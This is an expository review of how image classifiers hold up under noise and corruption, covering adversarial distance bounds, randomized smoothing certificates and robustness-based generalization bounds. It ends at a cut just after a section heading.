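Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of the network ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained each copy on one kind of distorted image. The distortions included uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

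The networks beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look similar to people. Training on more distortions did not help much. Networks trained on all the distortions except one of these two noises were right only 11% to 14% of the time on the one left out, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

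The noise in this experiment was very strong. Before adding uniform noise, the researchers converted the photographs to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30%. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that their noise was far milder, and they got better results. So robustness to one type of noise can fail completely to carry over to another, but sometimes it carries over at least partly.

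A model trained on noisy images may still fail when those images change in a way that people can hardly see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an Inception network on images with Gaussian noise. On the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the network was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly and 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same noise but are saved as JPEGs.

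### Noise training helps with fine detail and hurts in fog

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain part of this pattern by frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but natural images are strongest at low ones, so the noise mainly drowns out fine detail. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely on low frequencies instead. This should help it withstand corruptions that alter fine detail but make it less accurate in fog or low contrast, which mostly alter low frequencies.

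They tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to the CIFAR-10 test images. They trained one network on clean images and another on images with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1 on the pixel scale. For a third, they used AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, but removed its brightness and contrast changes. The table shows accuracy on some of the corruptions.

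| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

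Noise training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but it nearly tripled the error in fog, from 10% to 28%. A tester who tried only shot noise and impulse noise would have seen a large improvement and missed the harm. The mean corruption error, which averages the ratios of the noise-trained network's errors to the ordinary network's, fell only from 100 to 98.

Yin and colleagues also created noise that contained only the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors on it as the noise-trained network, which is consistent with their explanation.

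Another prediction failed when Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same strength at each frequency as real fog. Accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because images have little content there, but can't ignore low ones. Frequency therefore explains the results for noise better than those for fog.

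AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, which suggests that variety in training matters more than noise itself. In 2022, *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* extended this approach by adding the wave patterns themselves to the training images. On CIFAR-10, this greatly reduced the network's sensitivity at all frequencies.

### Better results from tuned noise

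Rusak and colleagues present the best case for Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding noise to half of the images in each batch. Of the several noise levels they tried, σ = 0.5 on the pixel scale worked best.

| Training | Clean images | All of ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
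| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are types of noise. Judging from the averages, accuracy rose from about 27% to about 59% on these three, and by only 4.8 points on the other 12. Accuracy on clean images barely fell. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of image transformations, did better on the other 12 corruptions.

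Ford and colleagues had found a smaller benefit. Rusak and colleagues note that Ford's team used a different network, trained it from scratch and added noise at random levels to every image.

The file format may also explain part of the disagreement over fog. Rusak and colleagues tested on the published JPEG files, while Ford and colleagues used both these files and images they had corrupted directly. On the directly corrupted images, noise training reduced accuracy from 60% to 54% in fog and from 45% to 39% at low contrast. On the JPEG files, the noise-trained and ordinary networks were within 0.2 points of each other on both corruptions. Compression adds small errors, and a noise-trained network presumably tolerates these better, which would hide the harm noise training does in fog.

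### Gains follow resemblance

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that keeping the test corruptions out of training, as developers usually do, is not enough to make the test fair. For example, a network that never trained on motion blur may still have trained on images that look much the same, made by overlaying copies of a photograph shifted sideways.

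They used a network trained on ordinary images to measure how closely a corruption resembles a training scheme. Each corruption or training transformation changes the values in the network's last hidden layer, and they averaged this change over many images. The distance from a corruption to a training scheme is the distance between the corruption's average change and the closest average change among 100,000 transformations sampled from the scheme.

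Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, though not for brightness, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks whose training images resembled the corrupted images usually made fewer mistakes.

Only a few training images need to resemble a corruption for a network to withstand it. In one experiment, networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until its share of the mixture was almost zero. This is why the researchers use the distance to the nearest transformation rather than to the average one.

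Finally, they built new test sets from corruptions that were, by their measure, unlike those in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Training methods that had done well on the original benchmarks did significantly worse on the new ones, although some still beat ordinary training. Part of the earlier progress therefore came from training that resembled the original benchmarks' corruptions.

Resemblance also helps explain an apparent conflict between two experiments. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions except one, and accuracy on the missing one was at least 85% in all 13 cases they tried. Geirhos and colleagues got 11% to 14% with a similar design. CIFAR-10-C contains several noises and several blurs, so most corruptions closely resemble another in the set. Geirhos and colleagues also trained on a noise that looks to people like the one they left out, but evidently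 the two were not similar enough for the network at such strengths.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are trained on millions or billions of images, many of them already blurred, compressed or badly lit. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds these models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because they have trained on them, but less so to noise, blur and snow. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), however, describes modern models as still sensitive to corruptions that people can often see through.

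*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures* points out that many benchmark questions get almost the same answers whatever the corruption, so they provide little evidence about robustness. Mild corruption sometimes even raises accuracy. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes other recent work that tested 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. A comparison of 84 CLIP-family models, which match images with text, found that sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the part of the model that processes the image. A good score on clean images, or on one corruption, is therefore a poor substitute for testing the corruption that matters.

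A vision-language model can also appear stable because its answer depends little on the image. *Response Wide Shut?* measured the effect of corruptions at several stages of processing and found it weaker in the final answers than in earlier stages. The answers looked more robust because visual information reached them poorly. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) includes both questions that depend on the picture's content and questions that mostly require reasoning, to detect when a model relies on the question's wording instead of the image. Testers can also detect this by replacing the image with a blank one, just as they can replace tabular inputs with zeros.

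### From an error rate to a distance

An adversarial perturbation is the opposite extreme from random noise because someone has searched for it, but the two are connected geometrically. Suppose a classifier is right at an input x, and the boundary beyond which it is wrong is flat and lies at a Euclidean distance d from x.

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input. Only the part of the noise that is perpendicular to the boundary can carry x across it. However many inputs there are, this part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. The classifier makes a mistake when this number exceeds d, so

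error under noise = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error).

| Error under noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

The distance to the boundary grows very slowly as the error falls. For the boundary to be 1 away, the error would have to be about 10⁻²³, which is too small to confirm by sampling in practice. If the model makes no mistakes on 1,000 noisy copies of an image, the error could still be as high as 0.30% at 95% confidence, so a flat boundary could be as close as 0.27.

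These distances are tiny compared with the noise. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a typical noise vector with σ = 0.1 has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. If 1% of such vectors cause a mistake, a well-chosen change of length 0.23, about 170 times shorter, will also cause one. Spread evenly over the image, that change would alter each input by 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file.

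Random noise is inefficient because nearly all of it points in directions that don't lead toward the boundary. The noise vector has a length of 39, but its component along the shortest line to the boundary is typically only about 0.1. An attacker puts the whole change along that line. The noise vector's length grows with the square root of the number of inputs, but its component along that line does not grow.

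### The square root of the number of inputs

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, turned this observation into a theorem. They ask how long a typical noise vector must be to change a prediction with probability ε, and divide that length by the distance d to the boundary. For a linear classifier with n inputs, equal independent Gaussian noise in each and ε below one third, the ratio lies between

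√n × √(1/(2 ln(1/ε))) and √n × √(1/(1 − √(3ε))).

At ε = 1%, the limits are 0.33√n and 1.10√n. The exact value for a flat boundary is 0.43√n, which gives the factor of about 170 for the colour image. The theorem also covers curved boundaries, with slightly wider limits, if the boundary near x fits between two closely spaced parallel planes.

To see whether this describes real networks, the researchers tested VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images with uniform random noise, ranging from sparse noise, which changes a few pixels a lot, to dense noise, which changes all of them a little. Their formula needs one constant, which they had found by testing a linear classifier on handwritten digits. With that same constant, the formula accurately predicted the amount of noise needed to change VGG-19's predictions 1.5% of the time. It also roughly predicted how coarsely they could round an image's colours before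 the predicted label changed. Most images kept their label even when the colours were heavily rounded, for example to 3 bits.

The square-root factor depends on the noise being spread over many directions. For correlated Gaussian noise whose variances add up to 1, it becomes

‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖,

where w is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and ‖·‖ is length. If all the noise lies along w, the ratio is 1 and the noise is about as harmful as an attack of the same length. A test with independent noise could therefore greatly underestimate the harm done by a fault that shifts many inputs together.

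Yin and colleagues found harmful directions of this kind without searching separately for each image. They added a single wave pattern to each colour channel, with a length of 24 per channel, or about 42 across all three. Some waves reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognize what the images showed. Independent noise of a similar length does much less damage. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, the median length of Gaussian noise needed to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify an image was 39.

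### Tests of the link in real networks

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on individual images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the loss, to search for the nearest error. If the boundary is flat, the distance from the image to that error should be 2.33 times the noise level.

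Most images were close to this prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial perturbations deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues conclude that the closeness of adversarial examples is unsurprising given a network's error rate under noise, since even a linear model with that error rate would have errors just as close.

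The formula is less reliable for a single image. Given copies of a panda photograph with added noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error about 0.25 away, and the search found one at 0.19. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. The measured distances are upper limits, because a search can miss the nearest error.

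If noise and adversarial perturbations were as closely linked as the formula suggests, training against one should give similar protection against the other. Rusak and colleagues measured both kinds of protection. They trained one network on Gaussian noise and another against a separate network that kept learning which distribution of independent pixel noise did the most harm.

| ResNet-50 training | Median noise length for a mistake | Clean accuracy in attack test | Accuracy under attack, length up to 0.12 |
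|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 75.2% | 41.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 75.3% | 49.0% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 75.7% | 50.1% |

The network trained on learned noise withstood 3.5 times as much Gaussian noise as the ordinary network, but its accuracy under attack was only 9 points higher. If its distances to the decision boundary had also grown 3.5 times, an attack of length 0.12 should have harmed it no more than one of length 0.034 harms the ordinary network, and its accuracy would probably have been well above 50%. So noise training moved the boundary away in most directions, but by less in the directions an attacker would use.

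Training on adversarial perturbations works better against attacks but doesn't reliably protect against corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way had 58.1% accuracy under the same attack but only 29.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary network. Much of the loss reflects its lower accuracy on clean images, which was 60.5%. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3% to 80.9% but reduced accuracy at the lowest contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

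### A result about noisy images

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around an image, and let μ be the probability that the network is wrong on a noisy copy. If μ is below 50%, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

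The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. For any network with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

The theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean image. A classifier could be right on every image within 38.96 of a clean 224 × 224 colour image and wrong on every image farther away. With σ = 0.1, nearly all the noisy copies lie between 38.6 and 39.0 from the clean image, and about 1% of them are misclassified. A typical copy is then only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, while the clean image is almost 39 from one.

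The searches around clean images show that real networks differ from this example. In the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested, errors were already nearly as far from the noisy copies as the theorem allows. A network can therefore push errors much farther away only by making fewer mistakes on noisy images. That is hard, because even a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 misclassified 22.5% of test images with the same noise.

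### Using noise to expose weak defences

Many proposed defences against adversarial perturbations later turned out not to work. Some only hide the gradient, so a search that uses it to find errors fails. The errors are still there, and an attacker can find them by searching in another way.

A noise test doesn't use the gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't affect the result. Ford and colleagues argue that a defence that moves the boundary farther away should usually reduce the error under Gaussian noise. They tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, including JPEG compression, coarser colours, denoising and random resizing. None improved accuracy under noise. This test, which takes little compute, would have given the developers of these defences reason to doubt their results.

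However, a defence can fail the noise test and still work. Ford and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained on adversarial perturbations. It was more robust than an ordinary network to small changes in every pixel, but less accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 (78.2% compared with 96.9%). The adversarially trained network appears to turn each pixel black or white before using it. If the threshold is halfway between the two, no change of up to 0.3 can turn a black pixel white, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 does this to about 5% of black pixels.

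Passing the noise test does not show that a defence works, because training with noise can greatly improve a network's performance under noise while leaving it open to attack. A defence that doesn't improve performance under noise needs closer examination, but even one that does must be tested with a strong search for errors.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can give a real guarantee if it becomes part of the classifier. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed this idea, called randomized smoothing, in 2019. They start from any classifier f and build a new one, g, which returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. In practice, it works as follows:

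1. Choose a noise level σ, and usually train f on images with that much noise.
2. Make a small number of noisy copies of the input and see which class f returns most often.
3. Make many fresh noisy copies and count how many of them f puts in that class.
4. From this count, calculate a lower confidence limit p for the true share of noisy copies in that class.
5. If p is above 50%, return the class with a certified radius of R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, return no answer.

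The copies in step 3 must be fresh for the same reason that developers should not use a test set to choose a model.

The certified radius means that no change to the input shorter than R can alter the answer of g. To see why, suppose f returns "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies, and an attacker moves the image by a distance r. The noise now surrounds a different point, so the share of "cat" answers changes. For a given p, this share falls furthest if the region where f answers "cat" ends at a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. By the formula for a flat boundary, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, the share is at least

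Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above 50% as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). For the original classifier, a flat boundary was an approximation that might be wrong. For the smoothed classifier, it is the worst case, so the guarantee holds whatever the real shape of the boundary.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and f gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, p is 0.001^(1/1,000), or 0.9931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. If only 990 of the copies agree, the radius falls to about 0.49.

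More copies increase the radius, but slowly:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

A higher σ would increase the radius faster. With σ = 1 and 1,000 copies in agreement, the radius would be about 2.46. But stronger noise makes images harder to classify. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks on noisy ImageNet images, accuracy was 73.9% at σ = 0.1 and 54.0% at σ = 0.8.

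### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to g, not to the original classifier f. f may classify all 1,000 noisy copies as "cat" and still misclassify an image very close to the clean one, in a region so small that none of the copies fall in it. To keep the guarantee, a developer has to use g, which runs f hundreds or thousands of times for each answer. Because the test relies on sampling, the certified radius for a given image also has a chance of up to 0.1%, at 99.9% confidence, of being too large.

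A certified answer can also be wrong. A classifier that always answers "cat" would get a certificate for every image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with at least a given certified radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

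A radius of 0.5 is small for a photograph. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows a change of about 0.0013 in each input value, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Darkening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by about 39, far outside the radius. Many networks handle such a change well, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that they will.

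## Does stability under noise guarantee a small gap between training and held-out error?

No, a model can be stable around every training example and still do no better than guessing on new ones. For example, if training labels are assigned by coin toss, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training example has zero training error but 50% error on new examples. If every pair of training inputs is more than 2 apart, no perturbation shorter than 1 can change any prediction on the training set. For images of 784 pixels, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03 has a length of about 0.84, so adding it to the training images changes practically no predictions.

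Labelled data are often scarce, and if stability around the training examples guaranteed a small gap, developers could train on all their data without setting any aside. Theorists have looked for extra conditions that would make this guarantee hold. Experimenters have asked the more modest question of whether stability predicts which of several networks has the smaller gap.

### Algorithmic robustness

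In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor define algorithmic robustness by dividing the space of possible examples (input-label pairs) into K regions that do not depend on the training data. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the trained model's loss on any training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other example in the same region.

Suppose a classifier's decision boundary stays at least a distance γ away from every training input. We can divide the input space into regions less than γ across, then split each region by label. A new example in the same region as a training example then has the same label and gets the same prediction. The two examples therefore have the same loss, so ε is 0.

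Algorithmic robustness is stricter than passing a noise test because it applies to every point in a region containing a training example, while a noise test samples random points near the example. Algorithmic robustness also differs from what learning theorists call stability, which means that removing one training example hardly changes the model.

Let L be the largest possible loss and n the number of training examples, drawn independently from one source. Xu and Mannor prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error and the training error of a (K, ε)-robust algorithm's model differ by at most

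ε + L × √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The proof splits the gap into two parts. The first is the difference between the average loss on new examples and the loss on training examples in the same region, which is at most ε. The second comes from sampling, because the training set will contain too many examples from some regions and too few from others. For example, a region with 2% of the probability might receive 2.3% of the training examples. The proof sums the absolute values of these discrepancies over all regions and multiplies the total by L.

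The discrepancies depend only on how many examples fall in each region, so fitting the model can't make them worse. Their total is large only if some group of regions receives far more training examples than expected. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this for each group. K regions can form 2^K groups, and adding up the chances for all of them produces the term K ln 2.

A model may be wrong throughout a region that contains no training examples. The sampling term accounts for this, because such a region likely has low probability.

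### Too many regions

The sampling term grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a model has 10 inputs, two possible labels, 50,000 training examples and a loss of at most 1. Splitting each input's range in half gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, or 2,048 regions with the two labels. At 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.24. Even if ε and the training error are both zero, the bound still allows a true error of 24%.

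With 20 inputs, there are 2,097,152 regions and the sampling term is 7.6, which is too large to rule out any gap between training and held-out error. Getting it back to 0.24 would take about 51 million training examples.

Half the range of an input is also a wide interval, so ε would be small only if the loss stayed nearly constant while all the inputs varied by up to half their range. Smaller regions would make ε smaller, but cutting the range of each of 10 inputs into quarters gives 2,097,152 regions again, and a sampling term of 7.6.

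For the nearest-neighbour classifier with random labels, ε is 0 when the regions are small enough. Its boundary is at least 1 away from every training input, so the regions can be almost 1 across. But filling the space of 784-pixel images takes more than 10⁸⁸⁹ regions of that size, so although the theorem still holds, its limit is far too large to rule out an error of 50%.

Limiting ε is also difficult for neural networks. Xu and Mannor consider a network with d layers in which the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most α. With a common type of unit, whose output never changes faster than its input, the prediction changes by at most α^d times the change in the inputs. If α is 2 and d is 10, this factor is 1,024, so guaranteeing an ε of 0.1 requires regions about 0.0001 wide. The factor depends heavily on the number of layers but not on how many units each layer has.

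### Is robustness necessary for generalization?

Xu and Mannor also claim that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalization. Under this form, the model's average loss on a randomly drawn test set as large as the training set may exceed its training loss only by an amount that shrinks to zero, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sets grow. They prove that this condition holds exactly when any excess of the true error over the training error also shrinks to zero, and conclude that robustness is a fundamental property of successful learning.

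The equivalence is correct but has little to do with noise. The weaker form requires only that the loss on a typical test set is not much higher than the training loss, which is almost the definition of generalization. It does not involve regions or nearby examples.

A model can generalize without being stable under noise. For example, a classifier might round its input to the nearest whole number and answer "odd" or "even". If all inputs in training and in use are whole numbers, its training and held-out errors are both zero. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the inputs makes the classifier wrong about 31% of the time, but noisy inputs never occur in use.

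### Counting only the regions that contain data

Xu and Mannor suspected that the sampling term could depend less on K, but left this as an open problem. Other researchers later showed that for some distributions the discrepancies really do grow with √K. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, get around this by using T, the number of regions that contain at least one training example. Their sampling term is

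L × [(1 + √2) × √(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n].

K now appears only inside a logarithm. L also becomes the largest loss of the trained model itself, rather than of any model the algorithm might have chosen. For the example with 20 inputs, where the old term was 7.6, the new one depends on how concentrated the data are:

| Regions with training examples | New sampling term |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 |
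| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 2.19 |

Kawaguchi and colleagues report that real data often fall in only a small fraction of the regions. They also prove that T grows very slowly with n if the region probabilities fall off exponentially when sorted from largest to smallest. But the bound is useful only if T is small compared with n, not just with K. In the example, the term is below 1 only if all 50,000 training examples fall in 291 or fewer of the two million regions.

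The new term can be worse than the old one when there are fewer regions. With 10 inputs, the new term is below the old value of 0.24 only if the training examples occupy at most 37 of the 2,048 regions.

### One mixed region is enough

Than, Phan and Vu (2024) argue in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that ε is the more serious problem. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, ε can only be 0 or 1. If the classifier gets a training example right but would get another example in the same region wrong, ε is 1, and the bound is useless however well the classifier does everywhere else.

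They claim that this happens even to the best possible classifier when classes overlap, so that inputs arbitrarily close together can have different labels. The best classifier always picks the more probable label, so when two neighbouring examples have different labels, it is right about one and wrong about the other. According to their theorem, no division into a finite number of regions can avoid this.

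That claim is too strong, because the proof assumes that examples with different labels share a region, while Xu and Mannor's own examples of classifiers give each label its own regions. Suppose the inputs carry no information about the labels, and 90% of the labels are "yes". The best classifier always answers "yes" and is wrong 10% of the time. With one region for each label, its loss is constant within each region (0 for "yes" and 1 for "no"), so ε is 0. With 50,000 training examples, the sampling term is only 0.013, so the bound is quite tight.

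The objection is still serious for trained classifiers. A developer has to fix the regions before training, without knowing where the decision boundary will be, so the boundary will cross some of them. One training example in a region it crosses is enough to make ε equal 1.

Xu and Mannor partly address this with pseudo-robustness, which allows the condition to fail for some training examples and adds their share to the bound. If the boundary crosses regions that contain 3% of the training examples, the bound rises by 0.03 instead of 1. This helps only if the share is small, and in large image networks the share is close to 100%.

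### Averages instead of worst cases

Than and colleagues replace the worst-case difference in each region with the average difference between the loss on a training example and the loss on a random new example from the same region. If a network gets every training example in a region right and 10% of new examples there wrong, the average difference is 0.1, while the worst-case difference is 1. They weight each region's average by the region's share of the training examples, then add the training error and Kawaguchi and colleagues' sampling term. A simpler version of the bound uses the network's average error on new examples in each region and leaves out the training error.

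They calculated these limits for 20 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 regions centred on randomly chosen validation images. The table shows the limits for four of the networks at 99% confidence.

| Network | Held-out error | Worst-case limit | Average-difference limit | Average-error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 152.7% | 91.7% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50, first version | 23.9% | 143.1% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
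| ResNet-152, second version | 17.7% | 133.7% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| Swin Transformer B, second version | 15.9% | 134.5% | 55.1% | 44.4% |

The worst-case limit is above 100% for all 20 networks, while both limits based on averages are below 100%. Taking the worst case separately in each region barely lowered the limit (from 133.7% to 133.3% for ResNet-152), because about 99.6% of the training images were in mixed regions. In a mixed region, the network got some training image right and some validation image wrong, or the reverse.

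Nobody can calculate the average difference from training data alone, because it involves the loss on new examples. Than and colleagues estimated it from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They acknowledge that these estimates may not reflect the true values, so the finding that the limits fall below 100% is only empirical. They also note that processing the training set can take a lot of computation.

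But a developer with 50,000 labelled held-out images hardly needs such a bound. If those images played no part in choosing the network, Hoeffding's inequality shows with the same 99% confidence that the network's true error is at most 0.7 percentage points above its error on them. For ResNet-18, this gives an upper bound of 30.9%, compared with 62.5% from the better of the two new bounds.

The new limits might still help explain why some networks generalize better than others. Without its sampling term, the average-difference limit had a correlation of −0.977 with accuracy across the 20 networks. However, the worst-case limit without its sampling term is the training error plus 1, and it had a correlation of −0.956. For these networks, training error alone therefore predicted accuracy almost as well as the measure of local stability did.

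In their 2025 follow-up, Than and Phan tried to calculate a limit on error without measuring the loss on new examples. They dropped the robustness term, which left the training error plus a margin that is the same for every network. The best of their three ways of drawing 200 regions used the validation images and gave a margin of 26.5 percentage points, at a claimed confidence of 95%. They applied this limit to 30 unmodified networks, whereas most earlier limits below 100% applied only to compressed or randomized versions of a network.

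The guarantee fails for networks fitted to random labels because one step of the proof assumes that, given the trained network, the training examples are still fresh independent draws. This assumption is false because the training algorithm chose the network to fit those examples.

A constant margin also can't show which network has the smaller gap. ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, has a training error of 3.5% and a limit of 30.0%, while ResNet-152 has a training error of 5.2% and a limit of 31.7%. The transformer has the lower limit but the higher held-out error, 20.3% compared with 17.7%.

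### Ranking networks by their response to perturbation

Stability might be useful for comparing networks even if it guarantees nothing about any one of them. The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition at NeurIPS 2020 tested ideas of this kind. Entrants wrote programs that received a trained network and its training data, but no held-out data, and returned a number. The organizers scored how well these numbers tracked the gap between training and held-out error across many networks with different designs and settings.

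The second-place entry, by Sumukh Aithal and colleagues, measured how much standard image transformations of the inputs changed a network's output. The winning entry mainly measured how well the network's internal representations separated the classes.

In 2021, Yair Schiff and colleagues used the competition's networks to test perturbation response curves, which show a network's accuracy on training examples as the size of a perturbation grows. These are much like noise-error curves for the training set. They summarized each curve as a single number, using formulas modelled on the Gini coefficient and the Palma ratio, two measures of income inequality. On most of the competition's tasks, these scores predicted the gap better than the best earlier measures.

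For these predictions, they blended each training image with another from the same or a different class, instead of adding random noise. This probably matters because a blend moves an image towards other real images, and new examples are more likely to lie in that direction than in a random one. The result is therefore good evidence for testing with well-chosen perturbations, but weaker evidence for testing with Gaussian noise.

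A score that ranks networks doesn't give the size of the gap between training and held-out error. To estimate the gap from the score, a developer would need similar networks whose held-out errors are already known.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that good average results can hide failures. For example, a predictor that always ranks pairs of networks correctly in nine settings and always wrongly in a tenth is right 90% of the time on average, but a developer working in the tenth setting would do better by choosing at random. Dziugaite's team compared networks that differed in one respect, such as their width or the amount of training data, and found that predictors with good averages could fail badly for some of these changes.

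The predictors tested came mostly from theories about a network's weights and margins, so the results are only indirect evidence about perturbing the inputs. But the same thing could happen with a perturbation score, so developers should test one on networks like their own before relying on it.

### Noisy training images and noisy test images

A network can learn to withstand noise on its training images without learning to withstand it on other images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.15. With the same noise added, the network was 99.9% accurate on training images but only 77.5% accurate on test images, even though the researchers drew new noise every time it trained on an image.

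With 3,072 inputs, a typical noise vector has a length of about 8.3, so the network correctly classified nearly all noisy copies of its training images even though they were a considerable distance from the originals. Its gap under noise was still 22.4 points. An ordinary network in the same study was 95% accurate on clean test images, so its gap on clean images was at most 5 points. Ford and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, who found that robustness to adversarial perturbations also failed to carry over from training images to test images.

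A developer who ran the noise test on the training images would have measured an error of 0.1% instead of 22.5%. Stability therefore has its own train-test gap, and measuring it requires adding noise to held-out examples. Plotting error against noise level for both the training and held-out sets shows how this gap changes with the noise level.

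## Do the two checks predict accuracy on data from a different source?

Held-out error often predicts which of several models will be most accurate on data from a different source, but not how accurate it will be. Stability under noise is a weaker predictor. If a model relies on something that predicts the outcome only in the training data, it can do better than other models on both checks and still fail on data from a different source.

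### Noise as a distribution shift

Adding noise to held-out examples is itself a distribution shift, because the noisy examples follow a different distribution from the training data. The shift is unusually mild because the changes are small, raise input values as often as they lower them, and leave every example's correct label the same.

Few changes of source have all these properties. A new scanner may make every image brighter, which moves all the inputs the same way. Rising house prices change the outcomes but not the inputs. Prakash and colleagues apply their noise test only to small changes in the inputs and treat shifts like these as separate problems.

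### A rule that passes both checks and fails

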